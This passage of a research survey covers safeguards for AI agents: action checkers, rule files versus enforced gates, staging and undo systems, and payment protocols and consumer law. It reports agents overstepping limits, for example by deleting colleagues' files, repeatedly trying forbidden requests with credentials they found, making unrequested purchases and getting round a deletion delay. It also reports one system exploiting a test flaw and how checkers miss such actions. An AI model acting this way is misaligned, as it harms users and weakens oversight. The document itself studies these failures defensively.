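The miss rates are high partly because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one example, a user asked for the deletion of old experiment files within a range of tickets. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved. The checker could have known that the files belonged to someone else, but not that the user wanted to delete only their own. A careful human with the same information might also have guessed wrong. When a request leaves out this much, the sensible response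 is to ask the user rather than guess.

### Stating what the agent may touch

Yang and colleagues then gave each request an extra sentence stating its scope and submitted the same recorded actions to the checkers again. One such sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user named Alex and to one part of the software.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions missed: original / with scope | Authorized actions blocked: original / with scope |
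|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual, since a stricter checker normally blocks more harmless actions too. (Codex's smaller drop in false blocks could be due to chance.)

Once the checkers were given the scope, tool results also became useful. In the common procedure, the average miss rate fell from 58% to 9% with the scope sentence, and to 2% when the models were also given tool results. Tool results helped most with canceling jobs by number, where the command doesn't show who owns the job. With the scope sentence alone, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had tool results.

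Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from its checker therefore has a drawback, although showing them would expose the checker to prompt injection. As a compromise, the harness could look up the owner and status of each target and give the checker only those facts. Yang and colleagues did not test whether this approach would resist an attack.

The scope sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved only from 21% to 49%, partly because its checker blocked its repeated attempts to write to a file.

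Real users would probably gain less. Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were always complete and correct. Yan's participants mostly avoided setting even simple limits in advance. It may be easier for the agent to list the items it plans to delete and ask the user to confirm them before it starts. That would take one question per task, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how often an agent would need to ask or how well people would answer.

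All of these out-of-scope actions came from agents that were trying to help. Researchers have also tested checkers against agents told to evade them, and a miss rate measured on honest mistakes may not hold for those agents.

### Written rules compared with an enforced gate

Many teams state the limits in one rules file that every agent on the project reads. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate that blocks listed requests before they reach a service. The gate contains no model and only checks each request against a fixed list, so it works the same way whatever the agent has read or concluded.

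Dhuri turned off four coding agents' own permission prompts and gave them small programming tasks with no rules file, a 278-word rules file or a neutral file of about the same length. Three of the agents also faced temptations to overstep. For example, a request to a service was refused through the proper route but would have worked through a forbidden one, or a file the task did not require contained a login token with broad powers.

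With the gate in place, agents made at least one forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with a DeepSeek model. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests, seven of which came from a single run in which the agent kept trying different methods and credentials. In 7 of 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service, which rejected some of them.

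The study can't show whether the rules file reduced attempts, because five cases are too few and a mistake in Dhuri's script put the gate in front of the service in runs both with and without the file. One result hints that the file helped. In all five of its runs without the file, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found. With the file, which told agents not to use credentials they had not been given, it tried to use such a credential in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the request.

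The file also unexpectedly lowered one agent's score on hidden tests. One of its rules required payment calls and similar requests to carry a key that identifies repeats, so that a retry does not charge someone twice. Another required agents to do what the task specified and nothing more. Codex applied the rule about keys to parts of the program where the task had not specified it, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading was defensible, but argues that a control should not depend on which agent reads it.

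A gate avoids this problem only if someone can list the forbidden requests in advance. That is easy for a rule like "never call the route that deletes the calendar" but hard for "delete only what is out of date". For example, a gate could have enforced Jason Lemkin's code freeze, but it could not have determined which of a user's old branches were safe to remove.

### Judging danger and judging authorization

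Codex's checker rates an action's risk separately from how well the user's request authorizes it, so Yang and colleagues could see where it went wrong. With the original requests, it rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorized and approved all 74. With the scope sentence added, it rated only six as authorized and 76 as poorly authorized, so it could recognize the limit once someone had stated it.

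But it did not always act on that rating. Of the 76 poorly authorized actions, it blocked all 46 it classed as high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it classed as medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible or small. Approving an action for those reasons can be sensible when it affects the user's own files and a backup exists. It makes less sense for a colleague's files, because the user may have no right to put them at risk.

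Checkers seem to be better at judging whether an action is dangerous than whether it is authorized. Anthropic's checker usually recognized the danger even when it failed to stop an action, and it stopped about 94% of artificial attempts to leak data. But none of these tests compared the risk ratings with an independent measure of harm, and Turan found that the same model rated many more actions safe in one role than in another. A high risk rating is a good reason to stop an action, but a low one is weaker evidence that the action is safe.

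Authorization is harder because it depends on what the user wants, which the user may not have said, and a larger model can't recover an unstated limit. So before an irreversible action, a harness should check that the user has named both the action and its target, and ask if they haven't. If a limit is simple enough to list, a gate or a login with narrower permissions can enforce it without asking anyone.

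## Tests of systems that stage actions or undo them

An automatic checker evaluates a command before it runs, so it can only predict the effects. Staging and undo systems usually let the agent act first, in a way the harness can reverse, and then check what changed. This helps most with commands whose text reveals little about what they do, such as `python3 setup.py`, but only if the system can hold back or undo their effects.

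### GoEX and what followed

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for checking actions after they run, arguing that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it. Their system pairs each action with an undo action written by a developer or a language model. When a model writes the undo, GoEX can first test the pair on a mock database or a copy of the folder. For more certainty, it can leave a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, or save versions of files with Git. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so GoEX limits the possible damage through permissions, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues released working code but did not measure how much damage it prevented.

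Later designs undo a whole task rather than a single action. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a task as a transaction that commits only if the result meets the task's conditions, and otherwise rolls back or compensates. Such mechanisms are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

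### Cordon: one commit for the whole task

Cordon, a research system from June 2026, sits between the agent and its tools and handles each task in three steps:

1. While the agent works, Cordon writes its file changes to a shadow copy. The agent's later commands see these changes, but nobody else does. Messages and requests to outside services wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used for each new file, command or message.
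2. Cordon then checks the file changes, the waiting messages and the links between them together, against the agent's permissions and a set of written rules.
3. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real folder and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

*Cordon* states the condition for a commit as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

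T is the task's transaction, E its outgoing effects, and W and D the files it has written and deleted. Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t. The task may commit only if it satisfies everything in Cₜ, its outgoing effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still restore every local change. Because t is the moment of commit, a permission that the user withdrew during the task no longer counts.

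In the main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads a log that happens to contain an API key, summarizes the log, and prepares a message to the team on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they form a path from the secret to an outside service:

log → summary → Slack message

Cordon stops the message in the outbox because its rules forbid any path from a secret to a destination that lacks permission to receive it. A filter that searched the message for the key would miss an encoded or rephrased copy. Like Hossain and colleagues' monitor, Cordon can raise false alarms, because it tracks where the summary came from but doesn't check whether the summary still reveals anything secret.

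The main test used 45 workflows, each with a harmful step such as leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro committed the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defenses stopped 14, detected 5 only after the commit and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

The comparison somewhat overstates Cordon's advantage. The 45 cases combine five kinds of harm with nine kinds of defense, such as a sandbox or an output filter, so each defense faced only five cases. A product that combined several defenses might have stopped more than 14. Cordon's rules also describe what counts as a violation in tests of this kind, so its perfect score shows that it can enforce those rules, but not that they cover most of the harm that users encounter. Even if the 45 cases were a random sample of such harm, the true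 miss rate could be as high as 8%.

Two of the cases do show why it helps to look at a command's effects. In one, the agent ran what looked like a routine setup command, but the command added data to a file that controls remote logins. Cordon detected the change in the shadow copy. In the other, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder the agent was allowed to work in, but it deleted more files than a preset limit allowed. Such a limit could also have stopped Claude Code's deletion of 48,000 files, without any judgment about what the user wanted.

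### What Cordon costs

The same 45 workflows supplied the time figures, which include time spent waiting for approval.

| Setup | Average time per task | Model calls in total | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Cordon, all requests approved | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Cordon, mixed decisions | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |

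Excluding waiting time, tasks under Cordon were 25% to 28% faster than unprotected ones, mostly because Cordon stopped dangerous work early. Harmless tasks would not get the same benefit. Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of the time, excluding waits, and a harmless task that spent the same share on it would take about 30% longer than without Cordon.

The figures also imply a wait of only 12 or 13 seconds per approval, shorter than the median decision time in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, even with the simplest prompt. A person who reads Cordon's evidence carefully would probably add more delay than the table suggests.

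On harmless tasks from two standard tests, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without on one test, and 100% both ways on the other). Frequent false blocks would probably have lowered these scores, although the tests did not count false blocks directly.

A separate test compared Cordon with three ways of restoring a folder in Git. It measured recovery after five scripted failures, with 15 trials for each method.

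| Method | Median time to roll back | Median leftover differences | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's ordinary commands left untracked files behind. Adding the clean command removed them but did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fast partly because Cordon does the bookkeeping in advance. It took 179 ms, including the failed step and the check afterward, compared with 100 to 111 ms for Git. Either delay is trivial in a 25-second task, so complete recovery matters more than speed.

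### YoloFS: staging inside the file system

Cordon copies the working folder before it runs a command, which is slow for large projects. Zhong and colleagues avoided this in YoloFS by building staging into the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files.

When an agent's command changes a file, YoloFS puts the new contents in a separate store and points the file's path to them. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but leaves the real file in place. It can also rename a file without copying it. The agent sees the disk as if its changes had been made, but the real files stay the same until the user reviews and commits the session. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

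YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The abandoned steps stay in the record, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an agent's reading of a secret such as a password, so YoloFS also controls access to files while a command is running. If a command tries to open a file that the user has made no decision about, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file's name and the operation. The user can answer once or turn the answer into a rule, such as "read-only" for a whole folder. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access. A rule applies whatever program tries to open the file, so agents can no longer get around a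 refusal by trying a different command.

The malicious build described earlier read the user's private login key and changed the shell settings. YoloFS would ask the user about the key by name. It would stage the changes to the shell settings, so the agent could notice and undo them.

### Hidden damage and routine work

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would do this, using 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to tidy code also deleted documentation. In some tasks, the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script, while in others a compiled program hid it. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS.

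Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. In one of these, a program that should only have checked code for errors deleted two files. The agent found this unusual and went back to the snapshot from before the deletion.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes but thought they were part of the job. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent accepted this as normal for a deployment. An installer and a configuration repair tool overwrote settings, and the agent accepted those changes too.

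Zhong and colleagues count all 11 tasks as successes for YoloFS, because the three uncorrected changes were still in staging and a user could reject them. That fairly describes what the software did, but no users took part, and someone who relied on the agent's assurance that the new settings were "safe and expected" might commit the damage. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A build in a large project can change thousands of files, and the harmful change might be one line in a long list.

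Another test covered 112 routine operations, such as copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions without reducing success. Codex did equally well by running commands in a sandbox and asking only when one had to leave it. However, Codex's sandbox lets the agent change project files permanently, while YoloFS keeps those changes reversible. The count includes only interruptions that the agent had to wait for, so it leaves out the final review. A program answered every prompt with "allow", so the test measured how often YoloFS would interrupt a person but not how well the person would decide.

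The overhead was small. Speeds for reading and writing large files were within 2% of those of an ordinary Linux file system. In a long session that included building the Linux kernel, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds.

YoloFS covers only files. It would not have held back the request that deleted PocketOS's database, because that request went over the network to Railway's server. At most, it could have asked the user before the agent opened the file that contained the token, if that file was outside the project.

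### STRATUS: undoing repairs that make things worse

Some actions can't be judged on a copy. An engineer repairing a cloud service may learn whether a new setting works only when the live service starts using it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let agents make such repairs on a running system and automatically reverse the ones that make it worse. They measure how bad a state s is with

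μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of failed machines. The weights w are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity.

STRATUS records the system's state, then lets one agent run up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything. If the severity afterward is no higher than before, STRATUS commits the repair. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one example, a repair installs a faulty version of a program, the severity rises from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the earlier state. In another, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. STRATUS commits this repair because it compares only the starting and final severity.

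Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never rises above its starting level, assuming that undo always restores the earlier state exactly. To support this assumption, STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo and replaces some with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, particularly when a program has internal state or has interacted with outside systems.

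The guarantee also does not cover what happens during a repair. Customers of a live service would experience the rise to 30 even if STRATUS reversed it a few minutes later, and undo would not bring back orders lost in the meantime. The severity measure leaves out some kinds of harm, so a repair that cleared an alert by making private records public could lower μ and commit.

Chen and colleagues tested how much undo helps by removing parts of the system and comparing three versions on 13 repair problems. All three used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

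| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13 in an average of 223 seconds. Undo therefore made the agent more capable as well as safer, because each new attempt started from the original problem instead of the state the last attempt had left behind. A stronger model that usually succeeds on the first attempt would benefit less.

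On another set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved half, compared with 9.2% for an earlier agent. But in eight of these problems it took advantage of a flaw in the test, which was that restarting a faulty component removed the artificial fault. A restart would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

### POLAR: looking for an inverse first

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, moved the question of undo to before the action. Someone first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these notes for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and scores each step:

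- An exact inverse scores w, a number up to 1 that expresses the author's confidence in the note.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds at that moment, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for costs such as a cancellation fee.
- An effect that uses something up for good or reaches an outside party scores 0.

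The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating step with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.05 scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks the call.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on tau-squared-bench, the simulated customer-service test, and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and industry. The reward ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the agent completed the task.

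| Industry | Models that did better with POLAR | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

The four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but the two strongest did worse. In a follow-up test, Kang and colleagues removed most of the notes for one of the weaker models, so that POLAR blocked almost every change. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. Searching for an inverse had no measurable advantage there over blocking nearly every change, so the weaker models may have gained simply because they couldn't make wrong changes.

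Treating irreversible actions as wrong can block ordinary customer requests. In the retail tests, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. Kang and colleagues did not label any of the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so a false-block rate can't be calculated from their results. They also acknowledge that reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

When a score is low, asking the customer would be better than refusing. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks, but they withheld its results because their records conflicted. They also never ran the undo sequences that POLAR found, so POLAR's notes could be as unreliable as the labels that Waghmare and Sufi reviewed.

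### When restoring an agent repeats an action

Staging can delay an effect on an outsider, but it can't make the effect reversible. Once Cordon has released a message, it can only keep a record and support compensation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of controls for long-running agents, notes that compensation can fail. It can also do harm, since a refund moves money as a payment does. *Agent libOS* (2026) sensibly treats each compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own authorization.

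Restoring an agent can cause new damage. Suppose an agent pays a bill, crashes and resumes from a snapshot taken before the payment. Its memory no longer includes the payment, so it pays again. Banks and other services can recognize a repeated request by its reference number, much as Gray's log numbers prevented a cash dispenser from paying twice. But *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a restored language model may generate a new number, in which case the bank accepts the second payment as a new one. The paper lists reports of problems with repeated or restored tool calls in 12 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents.

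The same thing can happen without a crash if a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small open-weight models on 12 workflows, including a wire transfer and a subscription renewal. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but they also finished correctly without the confirmation in only 46.7% of those cases.

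When the harness simply retried after an error, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. Attaching a fixed number to each request, so that the service could recognize a repeat, reduced this only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 workflows used services that checked the number. The agents always recovered without causing a duplicate in those three, while every retry caused a duplicate in five workflows that had no protection.

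A harness can reduce the risk by creating the number once, saving it outside the agent's memory before sending the request, and reusing it after a restart. If the service ignores such numbers, the harness should check whether the first request went through before sending another. The harness may lack information about which services need these precautions. According to *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), the standard MCP hints do not fully express any of the guarantees that would prevent such errors.

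Tasks that cross several systems are harder still to undo. An agent may edit a file, add a row to a database and call a web service, and each of these systems saves versions in its own way or not at all. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving every task an identifier that all of these systems record, so that the harness could restore snapshots where they exist and take compensating actions elsewhere. It leaves open when a harness should roll back and when it should let the agent repair the partial result. Rolling back one agent's work must also leave other agents' work intact. The simple undo commands that Waghmare and Sufi tested often failed to preserve other people's changes.

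### Who judges the commit

Holding an action back prevents harm only if the decision to allow or block it is right. Cordon relies on written rules and, for some actions, a person's approval. YoloFS leaves the decision to the user, while STRATUS uses a severity score and POLAR uses notes about each tool. Suppose an agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and prepares a payment to the wrong one. The payment reveals no secret, changes no sensitive file and triggers no alert. POLAR might block it as irreversible, but it would block the correct payment for the same reason. Distinguishing the two payments requires a check against what the user wanted.

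The evidence for these systems comes mainly from the people who built them. *Cordon* measured prevented harm on its own tasks, as did Zhong and colleagues, and some of the STRATUS researchers helped create the two benchmarks used to test it. POLAR was tested on another group's benchmark and had the most mixed results, although it also blocks actions outright, whereas the others hold or reverse them. An independent team could learn more by running several systems on the same tasks, including harmless ones.

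None of the tests measured whether people judge staged changes better than they judge commands. Researchers could start with the three tasks that Claude Code failed to correct under YoloFS. They could show one group of developers the original command for each task and another group the list of staged changes, mix these in with routine work, and count how many people in each group stop the damage.

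## What payment protocols and law provide when an agent pays

If an agent prepares a payment to the wrong supplier and the payment passes every check, the user depends on the payment system and the law to get the money back. Both had rules for mistaken and fraudulent payments long before agents existed.

### Stages in ordinary payments

A card purchase usually has up to four stages:

1. Authorization: the cardholder's bank checks the card and reserves the money.
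2. Capture: the seller claims the reserved money, often when it ships the goods.
3. Settlement: the banks move the money to the seller.
4. Dispute: if something is wrong, the cardholder can ask the bank to take the money back from the seller.

Until capture, the seller can cancel the order and release the money. A cardholder who notices an agent's mistake within an hour may be able to stop the purchase, but shops that sell tickets or downloads often capture the money at once. After settlement, a refund or a successful dispute only compensates for the purchase. The seller can contest the dispute, and someone still has to return the goods.

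Before a card payment is committed, the bank authorizes it by checking whether the card is valid, whether there is enough money and whether the purchase looks fraudulent. The bank does not check what the cardholder wanted. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), sellers, banks and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has released a draft framework for agents' purchases that would give all three access to this information.

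Other ways of paying are often harder to reverse. The table describes the usual position in the United States.

| Method | How a mistaken payment can come back | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The seller cancels or refunds it, or the bank accepts a dispute | Fairly good |
| Bank debit | The bank returns a debit that the consumer promptly reports as unauthorized | Good if unauthorized, otherwise up to the payee |
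| Wire transfer | The bank cancels it before the recipient's bank accepts it; afterward, the receiving side has to agree | Low |
| Instant payment | It is final within seconds, and the recipient can refuse to return it | Low |
| Cryptocurrency | Only the recipient can send it back, as with Lobstar Wilde's tokens | Very low |

The payment method therefore changes L in the cost rule. Suppose a $5,000 payment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and a check has a 90% chance of catching the error. If the agent pays by wire and the money is unlikely to come back, the check averts about $4.50 in expected losses. If it pays by card and the user can return the goods for $20, the check averts about two cents. A harness that requires approval above a fixed amount, whatever the payment method, will require it for too many card payments or too few wires.

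### What the user signs under Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to supply the missing information about what the user wanted. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version focused on purchases a user was present to approve. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases an agent makes while the user is away. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

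AP2 relies on mandates, digitally signed records that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account. It goes to the company that supplies the payment details (such as a digital wallet), the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Both mandates contain a code computed from the seller's final offer, so they no longer match the offer if it changes.

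A user who is present sees the final cart and signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. A user who plans to be away signs "open" mandates, which set limits on a purchase the agent hasn't found yet. These can limit the items, sellers, price, total budget and dates. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The open mandates name the agent's own signing key, so another program that steals them can't use them.

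The agent drafts the mandates but does not control the screen where the user approves them. AP2 calls this screen the "trusted surface" and does not allow a language model to run it. Conventional software must also do all the checking. AP2's limits are similar to the scope sentences in Yang and colleagues' tests, except that a program can check AP2's limits without interpreting language.

If a request is too vague for the seller to be sure of meeting it, the seller can require the user to come back and confirm. The bank can also ask for confirmation, as it can with an ordinary online purchase.

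### A $199 purchase under a $200 limit

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for the purchase of a pair of gold sneakers. They would fit an instruction to buy the sneakers in women's size 9 for no more than $200. The purchase works as follows:

1. The agent turns the instruction into limits: one pair of those sneakers in size 9, from one named shop, for at most $200. The permission expires after an hour.
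2. The trusted surface displays the limits. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and leaves.
3. The agent fills a cart at the shop, which signs an offer of $199 with standard shipping and 30-day returns.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that offer. In the sample records, it has signed both of them within 19 seconds of the open ones.
5. The user's wallet compares the price and the shop with the limits. It then releases a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
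6. The shop checks that the order contains only the permitted item, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate and charges the card.
7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt that refers to the mandate they accepted.

The wallet would not release the token if the price were $201, and the shop would reject an order for two pairs. A prompt injection on a product page could not change either decision, but it could lead an agent with looser limits to make a poor choice within them. AP2 leaves this risk in place and uses the limits to contain the loss. In the cost rule, a spending limit lowers L but leaves p about the same.

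AP2's protection against repeated purchases is weaker. The agent must not use the same open mandate for a second purchase unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first. When a confirmation gets lost, this rule prevents the automatic retries that caused duplicate charges in Sah and colleagues' tests. But the rule applies to the agent's own software. AP2 allows the wallet, the card network and the processor to reject a second use but does not require them to. If the agent's software failed and none of them rejected the second order, two valid orders could cost the user $398 under a $200 limit.

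An error in units, one suspected cause of Lobstar Wilde's loss, is also possible with AP2. The documentation defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so $200 is 20000, but one of its examples gives such a limit as 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget, though the example, 1000.00, looks like dollars. A developer who entered a $200 budget as 20000 could therefore allow the agent to spend $20,000. The user could catch this mistake on the trusted surface only if it displayed the budget as the checking software will read it.

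### When the agent misreads the request

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but they don't link the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted a login that the user approved weeks earlier for other purchases.

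AP2 would stop this purchase if the shop followed the protocol, because a seller must receive a valid checkout mandate before completing an order. The user who said not to buy anything would not have signed one. But an agent with a saved card and a shop account could use the normal checkout page instead. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's 48-hour delay in much the same way.

A misreading before the user signs is harder to deal with. Suppose the user wanted size 8, but the agent wrote size 9 into the mandate and the user approved it without noticing. The shop then sends what the mandate allows. Every signature is valid, and the record shows that the user authorized the purchase.

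The standard mandates have no place for the user's original words. AP2 starts from the agent's understanding of the task and does not specify how the agent arrives at it. It does this because it treats the user's conversation with the agent as private. But in a dispute over a misunderstanding, the original request is the most important piece of evidence.

The signature shows that the trusted surface displayed the limits and that the user approved them, but not that the user read them. Yan's participants often approved overreaching actions when asked. If a user approves a mandate with the same inattention, the signed mandate is still evidence against them. The documentation of UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds.

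AP2's stated aim is to provide "supporting evidence" that helps payment networks set their own rules for who pays for a mistake, and the specification leaves the details of dispute resolution to others. When a purchase breaks a signed limit, the evidence should be enough to decide who pays, because it shows that the seller or a payment company let through an order it should have rejected. If the purchase stays within the limits but the user did not want it, allocating the loss still requires a rule.

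### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

American Express has such a rule for some purchases. In April 2026, it announced tools for developers of shopping agents and a commitment called Agent Purchase Protection. The Paypers' *American Express launches ACE Developer Kit and Agent Purchase Protection* describes the commitment as protecting cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's error. The tools register the agent and the card, record what the cardholder intends to buy, and give the agent a substitute for the card number. The seller can also share the cart's contents, which an executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) could help settle disputes.

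The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* require the purchase to be on a US credit card that American Express issued, and the agent to be registered and use the company's tools. The agent must also have sent American Express a statement of what the cardholder intended to buy, and the cardholder must have authenticated that statement.

| | AP2 | American Express |
|---|---|---|
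| Who can take part | Any seller, agent or payment company that adopts it | Registered agents and eligible US cards |
| What the cardholder approves | A purchase or a set of limits | An intent to buy |
| Who bears the loss from an agent's error | Left to other rules | American Express, for eligible errors |

The last condition may exclude Luitel's shirt purchase. A user who told the agent not to buy anything had no intent to buy, so an agent reporting accurately would have had no intent to send. The protection seems better suited to the errors listed in Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors*, such as ordering the wrong size or using the wrong seller. Even then, the statement of intent has to be correct, because if it repeats the agent's misreading and the cardholder confirms it, the purchase will match the statement.

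Refunds do not prevent losses, and a cardholder who expects one has less reason to check an order. But American Express, which covers the loss, has more reason to exclude unreliable agents. For small purchases, the second effect could outweigh the first, because the company can compare thousands of orders while a cardholder sees only a few.

Specifications and laws can't show how often agents pay wrongly. The terms set out duties and remedies, and AP2's samples show how a correct purchase should work, but neither contains an error rate. Few records existed when the protection was announced. Fortune (2026) reported in April that relatively few people were using agents to buy things, and Nilson Report noted that cardholders still had to approve the payment before an agent could finalize a purchase. American Express could now count claims per purchase, which would help estimate the error rate.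 However, that count would miss errors that cardholders never noticed, and companies with less strict registration might see a different rate.

Other cardholders have less protection. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* named American Express as the only credit card provider to cover incorrect purchases by AI. It reports that banks otherwise hold the user responsible, as if the user had lent the card to a friend who bought the wrong thing. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss even if no one refunds it.

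### Regulation E and access given to an agent

Regulation E is the main federal rule on electronic transfers from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. It limits what a consumer can lose through an unauthorized transfer, which it defines as one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorized. An access device is a card, code or other means of access to the account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies the exclusion to a family member or coworker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is then "fully liable" for the transfers.

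The text does not mention AI agents, but the two most natural readings both go against the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer, and it was not unauthorized. If the company that runs the agent counts as a person with access to the account, the transfer falls under the exception for access that the consumer gave. The consumer could argue that the permission covered only one task and that the bank should treat anything else as theft. The family member example makes this argument difficult, because the consumer had given limited permission in that case too.

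Notifying the bank helps only with later transfers, so it can stop an agent that keeps making unwanted purchases but can't recover a single large payment already made.

Fraud may change the result, because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. If a prompt injection makes an agent reveal a debit card number and the attacker buys something with it, the consumer has a good claim because the attacker initiated the transfer. If the injection instead makes the agent pay the attacker directly, the attack and the loss are much the same, but the legal position is less clear because the bank can answer that the consumer's own agent initiated the payment.

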